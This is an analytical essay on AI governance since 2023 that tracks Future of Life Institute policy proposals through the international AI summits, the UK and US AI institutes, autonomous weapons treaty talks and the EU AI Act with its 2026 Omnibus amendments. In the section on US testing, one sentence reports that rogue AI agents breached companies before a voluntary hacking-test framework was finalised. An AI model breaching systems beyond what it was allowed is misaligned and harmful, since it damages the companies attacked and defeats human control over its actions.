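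The United States and Britain both returned as signatories for the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations as signatories at its release. The list kept by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since grown to 90 countries, including Russia and China, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The declaration was easy to sign, with the word "voluntary" appearing ten times and the word "safety" not at all.

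Many participants had instead wanted New Delhi to give middle powers a way to stop a few American and Chinese companies from keeping most of AI's benefits. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) found the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments", so they were disappointed too. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), a more cheerful account, describes a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. This describes the shift well, but governments were by then testing models for these hazards, so "theoretical" is a poor word for them.

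Brakel correctly reported when South Korea would host its summit. France held its summit 15 months after Bletchley instead of the planned 12, and the rumour he had heard that Canada would host next proved wrong. On FLI's timetable, governments would have held their seventh summit in November 2026, but they have held only four. The fifth will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

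### The two institutes

Both institutes that came out of Bletchley still exist under new names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of a government department and has no regulatory powers, but it tests models and publishes research. In one study, its staff found that leading open models had the hacking abilities that the best closed models had four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The gap matters to the argument about open release that Brakel found so hard, because it indicates how long a government has to prepare before anyone can download a dangerous ability.

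Taylor (2026) reported in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute also keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful systems. She described it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder. An institute that depends on companies' cooperation has a reason to stay on good terms with them, which is awkward if the public starts expecting it to police them.

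The American institute has fared worse. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story that PBS News published as *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' copy of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the "tiny" division has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

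American testing also remains voluntary. In August 2026 the White House finalised a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Brakel had welcomed the institutes because they would bring safety research into the public sector. The US government is now doing such work, but a month after finalising the framework it had still not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

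### A CERN, a faster climate panel and an enforcer

Brakel did not expect a single body to govern AI worldwide. He wanted international governance to cover three functions, possibly in different places: joint development of advanced systems, research that builds agreement about the risks, and enforcement.

Brakel's model for joint development was CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. He wanted governments to help build advanced AI and to oversee it, starting with the leading nations and adding others later. The partners would not need to share a site, since AI development does not require a particle accelerator. His proposal went further than FLI's paper for the summit, which had suggested a CERN-like institution only for safety research.

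Docker asked about a national crash programme like the Manhattan Project. Brakel would rather have called it Apollo, because the Manhattan Project "led to a bomb", and he did not want to depend on one state or one president. Docker worried that any such project would speed up the race, as the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic may have done when they set out to build AI safely. To prevent this, Brakel proposed a hard limit on the computing power available to private competitors. Without that limit, a public laboratory would be one more competitor, so his first function depends on enforcing it.

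The summits have produced nothing like this laboratory. At New Delhi the signatories took note of a voluntary network of institutions that use AI for science, which is useful but has little to do with controlling frontier models. The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate for the Geneva summit. She was director-general of CERN, the model for this laboratory, until 2025.

Governments have done much better on scientific agreement. At Bletchley many people were calling for an AI version of the UN climate panel, but Brakel was "not too excited", because he thought the world had to move faster on AI than it had on climate change. He also feared that companies would use one or two weak papers to make settled science look controversial. On the day he said this, the countries at the summit backed a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, led by Yoshua Bengio,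 as the UK government's *“State of the Science” Report* (2023) records. Bengio's team had an interim version ready for the Seoul summit six months later. The full International AI Safety Report followed in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026, whereas the climate panel usually takes more than five years to complete a full assessment.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI, had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended both. The first dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

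Brakel got the faster science he wanted, but it has not led governments to make rules more quickly. Two years after Bengio's interim report, they still had no common limit on any of the dangers it described. At New Delhi they agreed only that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remained important.

Brakel thought enforcement was the hardest function. He wanted to begin with the countries that expose the world to the biggest risks, because waiting for all 193 UN members would take too long. The Bletchley testing statement came closest to such a start, since its participants included the United States, Google and Meta. But China did not join it, and the participants made no enforceable rules.

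The summits support Brakel's doubts about starting with everyone, since the weakest text has the most signatories. But his own approach would let a few powerful governments decide first on a risk that everyone bears, which is hard to reconcile with his belief that developers need other people's permission. He hoped to widen the membership later, but he doubted that the world would ever consult everyone properly, and pointed out that countries without nuclear weapons have no say over a nuclear winter.

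### Autonomous weapons

FLI had asked Britain to keep autonomous weapons off the summit's agenda because a treaty process was already emerging elsewhere, but Brakel discussed them at the end of the interview. His greatest fear was a war over Taiwan in which American or Chinese systems mistake a ray of sunlight for an attack and escalate within seconds. He thought a treaty would be worth having even without the United States, Russia or China. It would restrain other countries, such as Turkey, which he said exported these weapons without restriction. It would also create a norm that influenced countries outside the treaty. His example was the treaty banning landmines, which the United States never ratified but largely followed.

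This fits with his plan to start with the leading powers on advanced AI, because in both cases he wanted to reach the countries that create the danger. Many states can build or buy armed drones, but very few can train a frontier model. The approach works less well for Taiwan, where the danger comes from two of the absent powers. Brakel hoped those powers would borrow the treaty's terms for a private deal, but his landmine example has become weaker. The United States agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in November 2024, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty.

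Brakel recalled that a UN resolution on these weapons had passed with over 160 votes in favour and, he thought, six against. The General Assembly's disarmament committee had approved it the day before the interview by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States voted for it, Russia voted against and China abstained. The resolution asked only for a report on governments' views, whereas UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had called that October for countries to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026. At the start of 2026, governments had not opened formal treaty negotiations and were still discussing possible elements of an agreement in a Geneva group where any one country can block a decision. With less than four weeks of the year left, they will almost certainly miss the target.

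## The EU AI Act: what the institute asked for and what became of it

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law about the uses of AI. Brakel summarised its design for Docker on the Future of Life Institute podcast. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, in which a city might take ten points from you for crossing on a red light and give you five for looking after an elderly relative. It classes other uses as high-risk, including hiring and critical infrastructure. Companies may sell AI for these purposes, but they have to show what data they used, what risks they see and what they have done about them. The Act barely regulates most other AI, and Brakel gave navigation in Google Maps as an example. Companies must still disclose when an AI generated a text, image or voice.

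Docker found it odd that Europe was ahead of the United States, where most of the big AI companies are. Brakel credited this partly to luck. The European Parliament had set up a special committee on AI some years earlier, and its members serve five-year terms, so for a while they didn't have to worry much about re-election.

### The hospital's chatbot

A law that regulates specific uses of AI is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Brakel gave the example of a hospital that builds a chatbot on GPT-4 to communicate with patients. Under the Act's first draft, he said, the hospital would be liable for "anything and everything" the chatbot produced, even though it might not understand the model it had bought.

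This was too strong. The Act assigns safety duties rather than liability for damage, and a chatbot that only books appointments would have carried few duties. But the gap was real, and people who otherwise had little in common with FLI also saw it. AI researchers including Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the pause letter, wrote a policy brief that 57 people and organisations supported. According to the Mozilla Foundation's announcement of the brief, the Commission's draft effectively exempted the developers of general-purpose models from several requirements.

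FLI commented on the Commission's white paper before there was a draft law. It dates *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) to August of that year, a few months after Brakel joined. *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), which lists Brakel as the contact, opens with general-purpose systems, then covers manipulation, whistleblowers and conflicts of interest.

In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, FLI drafted the missing articles in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*. Developers would have to assess foreseeable misuse, register their systems in an EU database and pass an outside assessment before selling them. A company that adapted a model for a high-risk use would also take on a provider's duties. FLI argued that one flaw in a general model could spread to hundreds of products, and that the model's developer was best placed to find it. It also appealed to European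 self-interest, since nearly all the developers were American or Chinese and the small firms that would otherwise have to comply were European.

By the summer of 2023 both the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had accepted that these developers should have duties. Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, asked for more:

- Outside assessors would have to certify every general-purpose system before its release.
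- Developers would check who their customers were and what they were doing with the system, as banks do.
- A new EU agency would coordinate enforcement, and developers would tell it about planned releases.
- Lawmakers would delete a clause in the Council's text that freed a developer from its obligations if its instructions excluded all high-risk uses.

Brakel and Uuk were right about the last of these. A developer could have escaped the law by adding a sentence to its manual, unless it had reason to expect misuse.

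### Who lobbied, and with what

Brakel blamed the Act's delays and complicated exemptions mostly on big American companies with "a lot of lobbyists". There is good evidence that they had far better access than their critics. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, counted 277 meetings on AI that members of the Parliament had registered that year by October. Companies and trade associations had 185 of them, and civil society groups, which include FLI, had about one in ten. Of the 97 meetings it counted for senior Commission officials, 84 were with industry.

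The same group put the tech industry's lobbying budgets at €113 million, up 16% in two years. According to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend*, FLI declared €446,619 for its EU advocacy in 2024, including salaries and fees for the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors. The industry outspent FLI by about 250 to 1, although the figures cover different years and FLI was one of many groups pressing for stricter rules.

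FLI also had influence through its website on the Act, which is popular, so many people who look up the law read it on the site of an organisation that lobbied over it. A page there by Brakel's co-author, Uuk's *The AI Act* (2021), advertises a newsletter with more than 40,000 subscribers and calls it the "go-to resource for EU policymakers".

The companies got some of what they asked for, although their access doesn't prove influence. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) published a white paper that OpenAI had sent to officials in September 2022. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, and objected to an amendment that would have classified systems as high-risk if they produced text that could pass for human writing. The Parliament's text of June 2023 contained neither the amendment nor the earlier wording that treated general-purpose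 systems as inherently high-risk. OpenAI may not have caused this, since Google and Microsoft wanted the same thing and Axel Voss, a conservative member of the Parliament, had complained that the high-risk label would cover many harmless activities.

In the final negotiations, the companies tried to weaken outside checks, one of FLI's main demands. Microsoft asked lawmakers to remove references to independent experts. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of articles. The US government suggested that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

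Like FLI, Corporate Europe Observatory wanted these models regulated, but it also thought that talk of existential risk had helped the companies by getting them meetings with politicians and distracting from present harms. FLI's work on the Act does not fit this criticism well, because Brakel and Uuk wrote about bias, invented answers and propaganda as well as weapons, and the duties they proposed would have cost the companies money straight away.

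Brakel's account leaves out the European opponents of the rules for general-purpose models. About 150 European companies signed an open letter against the rules. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the Paris start-up Mistral AI from its founding, helped initiate the letter. The most serious threat to FLI's main demand came from European governments.

### Three governments object

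When Brakel spoke to Docker on 2 November 2023, he thought the draft now placed responsibility where it belonged. By the time FLI published the interview on 17 November, France, Germany and Italy had reportedly come out against any regulation of these models, and the Parliament's negotiators had walked out of a meeting.

That weekend, Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) described a joint paper in which the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, short descriptions of what a model can do and where it fails. There would be no sanctions at first, though governments might add some later if companies broke the code. The governments reasoned that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology. The German digital minister, Volker Wissing, openly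 stated another motive, to play "in the top AI league worldwide". France's contender, Mistral, then had 18 employees, and Germany had its own, Aleph Alpha.

FLI replied in *Protect the EU AI Act* that companies such as OpenAI sell access to their models, so the models are products like any other. A hospital can add checks to its chatbot, but it cannot change the training data. FLI also noted that X, formerly Twitter, had left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation, and that many companies already published model cards without any requirement for outside verification. These are good answers to the joint paper. FLI exaggerated when it wrote that the three governments wanted to exempt the models from regulation "entirely", though a compulsory code without penalties comes close to an exemption.

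Negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December 2023. They kept binding duties for general-purpose models and reserved the heaviest for the most powerful ones. They also let developers use codes of practice to show that they comply, as the three governments had wanted. The Parliament secured fines to back up the codes. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

### What the Act requires of general-purpose models

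Developers of general-purpose models must document how they built and tested each model, and give the companies that build on it the information they need. Most open-source models are exempt from these two duties. Every developer must also have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. OpenAI now publishes such summaries and cites the Act as the reason.

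Developers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk". They must test it, including by attacking it, reduce the large-scale risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model from hackers. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, although a developer can contest this. The cluster of 100,000 chips from the earlier example would exceed that amount in less than three days.

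The Act's threshold is a tenth of the one for level 3 in FLI's own Safety Standards Policy, so it covers more models. But the Act is much less strict, because a developer only has to notify the Commission and does not need the approvals FLI wanted. FLI did not get compulsory customer checks either. The new agency FLI asked for became the AI Office, which is less independent than FLI wanted because it is part of the Commission.

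The hospital is better off than under the first draft because it can now get information about the model from the developer. It is less clear who pays when a patient is harmed. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to claim compensation, but the Commission dropped it in 2025. A revised product liability law that covers software will fill part of the gap from 9 December 2026.

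Brakel told Docker that the Act's fines were 4% to 6% of annual turnover, the two highest rates in the Commission's 2021 draft. The final Act sets a maximum of 7% for banned practices and 3% for most other offences. For developers of general-purpose models, the companies Brakel worried about most, the European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could still be fined €3 billion, so Brakel was right that the rules "have teeth", but the 3% rate is half his upper figure.

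### Audits, exports and armies

Brakel made three points about the Act's limits, and the final text supports him on the facts of each. He complained that outside auditing covered very few applications, even though FLI's scorecard had given the same draft a tick for audits. Under the final Act, most companies with high-risk systems assess themselves. Outside assessors mainly check some biometric systems and products that already needed an inspection, such as medical devices. General-purpose models don't need outside certification before release.

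Companies can decide for themselves that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk. Brakel mentioned this option in the interview without objecting to it, though four months earlier he and Uuk had called the same idea a potential conflict of interest. The Parliament's lawyers had also criticised a version of it.

Brakel also thought it a mistake that the Act covers only AI sold or used in the EU. He said a company in Slovakia could build a surveillance system for Uganda and ignore the whole law. That remains true, even for systems that are banned within the EU.

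He defended only one gap, the exemption for military AI, because European members of NATO were so divided that covering military AI would have prevented any agreement. He was probably right tactically. But the final exemption also covers national security, which includes much more than weapons, and a government that wants to use a surveillance system has an obvious reason to classify it as national security.

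### The code of practice and the new powers

The first code of practice for general-purpose models appeared in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. By 1 August, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed, as had Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the companies France and Germany had wanted to protect. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

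Developers that don't sign the code must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. The code is therefore firmer than the responsible scaling policies, though signatories do much of the checking themselves. They must bring in outside evaluators for the riskiest models, unless they search and cannot find a suitable one. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with the German group LobbyControl before the code was final, argued that large companies had already lobbied successfully for a much weaker text. It also reported that Google was doubtful about taking part and that Meta would not sign without major changes. Google signed in the end, so it is not always worth giving in to such threats.

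The developers' duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines. An implementing regulation sets out how the Commission can get access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. This is the nearest thing in the Act to the audit Brakel wanted, because the examiner has legal authority and the company cannot choose the questions. But the Commission examines a model only when it chooses to, whereas FLI wanted every model assessed before release. It is too early to tell how strict the Commission will be.

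### The AI Omnibus

In November 2025, before most of the high-risk rules had started to apply, the Commission proposed changing them in the AI Omnibus. Negotiators agreed on the final text on 7 May 2026.

| Rules | Original start | Start under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices in the original Act | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
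| Enforcement of those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Supporters argued that companies could not prepare properly because the technical standards and official guidance were late. They also wanted to spare smaller companies paperwork, so the Omnibus lets firms with up to 750 employees file simpler documents.

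EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups and Amnesty International, urged the Parliament to reject the omnibus. The groups thought the Commission should have produced the guidance on time instead of reopening the law. They also warned that systems sold before the new deadline may escape the high-risk duties unless someone substantially modifies them, which rewards companies for rushing systems to market. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) traced large tech companies' messages article by article through the Commission's wider package of digital reforms.

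The late standards are a fair reason for a delay, but they do not explain two other changes in the Omnibus. It moves AI in machinery from the Act's main high-risk rules to separate machinery law, a change EDRi attributes to pressure from industry and the German government. It also no longer requires companies that declare their own systems harmless to give their reasons in the public database. The argument about small firms is weak because a company with 700 employees can sell a surveillance system that affects millions of people.

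The Omnibus is a good test of Brakel's claim that lawmakers can loosen a strict first law more easily than they can add to a weak one.

Less than two years after the Act entered into force, lawmakers used the Omnibus to add a ban on AI for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. This was an easy case because hardly anyone will defend such systems in public. EDRi points out that companies may still export AI that the EU prohibits, a gap Brakel described in 2023. Lawmakers left that gap in place when they amended the Act. Missed risks therefore seem hard to add mainly when somebody profits from their omission.

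Brakel had allowed a couple of decades for a rollback, but the EU began one before most of its rules had taken effect. This counters Docker's objection that regulations are hard to get rid of, but it also weakens Brakel's case for starting strict. He imagined a society that tries a strict law, learns that it went too far, and then corrects it, but nobody had tried the high-risk rules, so nobody yet knew whether they were excessive. If companies and one large member state can get rules postponed that early, a strict first draft provides less safety than Brakel assumed. The duties for general-purpose models have held up better so far, perhaps because they had already taken effect.

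### Who copied the Act

Brakel expected other countries to borrow from the Act because a junior civil servant told to write an AI law would look for an example, and there are only so many ways to write a transparency rule. He named Brazil, where a Senate bill copied many of the Act's elements. The Senate passed that bill in December 2024, with prohibited uses, high-risk uses and duties for each. A year later, the lower house had still not voted on it.

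South Korea has gone further. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, borrows the European categories, with special duties for "high-impact" uses and for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. But it has no list of banned practices, and it lacks the penalties that made Brakel take the EU Act seriously. Its largest fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is trivial for a big AI company.

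He also thought American states might follow Europe, as California had done on data privacy. In May 2024 Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI that, like the Act, addresses decisions about jobs, loans and housing. The state postponed the law the next year, before it took effect, and a few months later the Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk rules.
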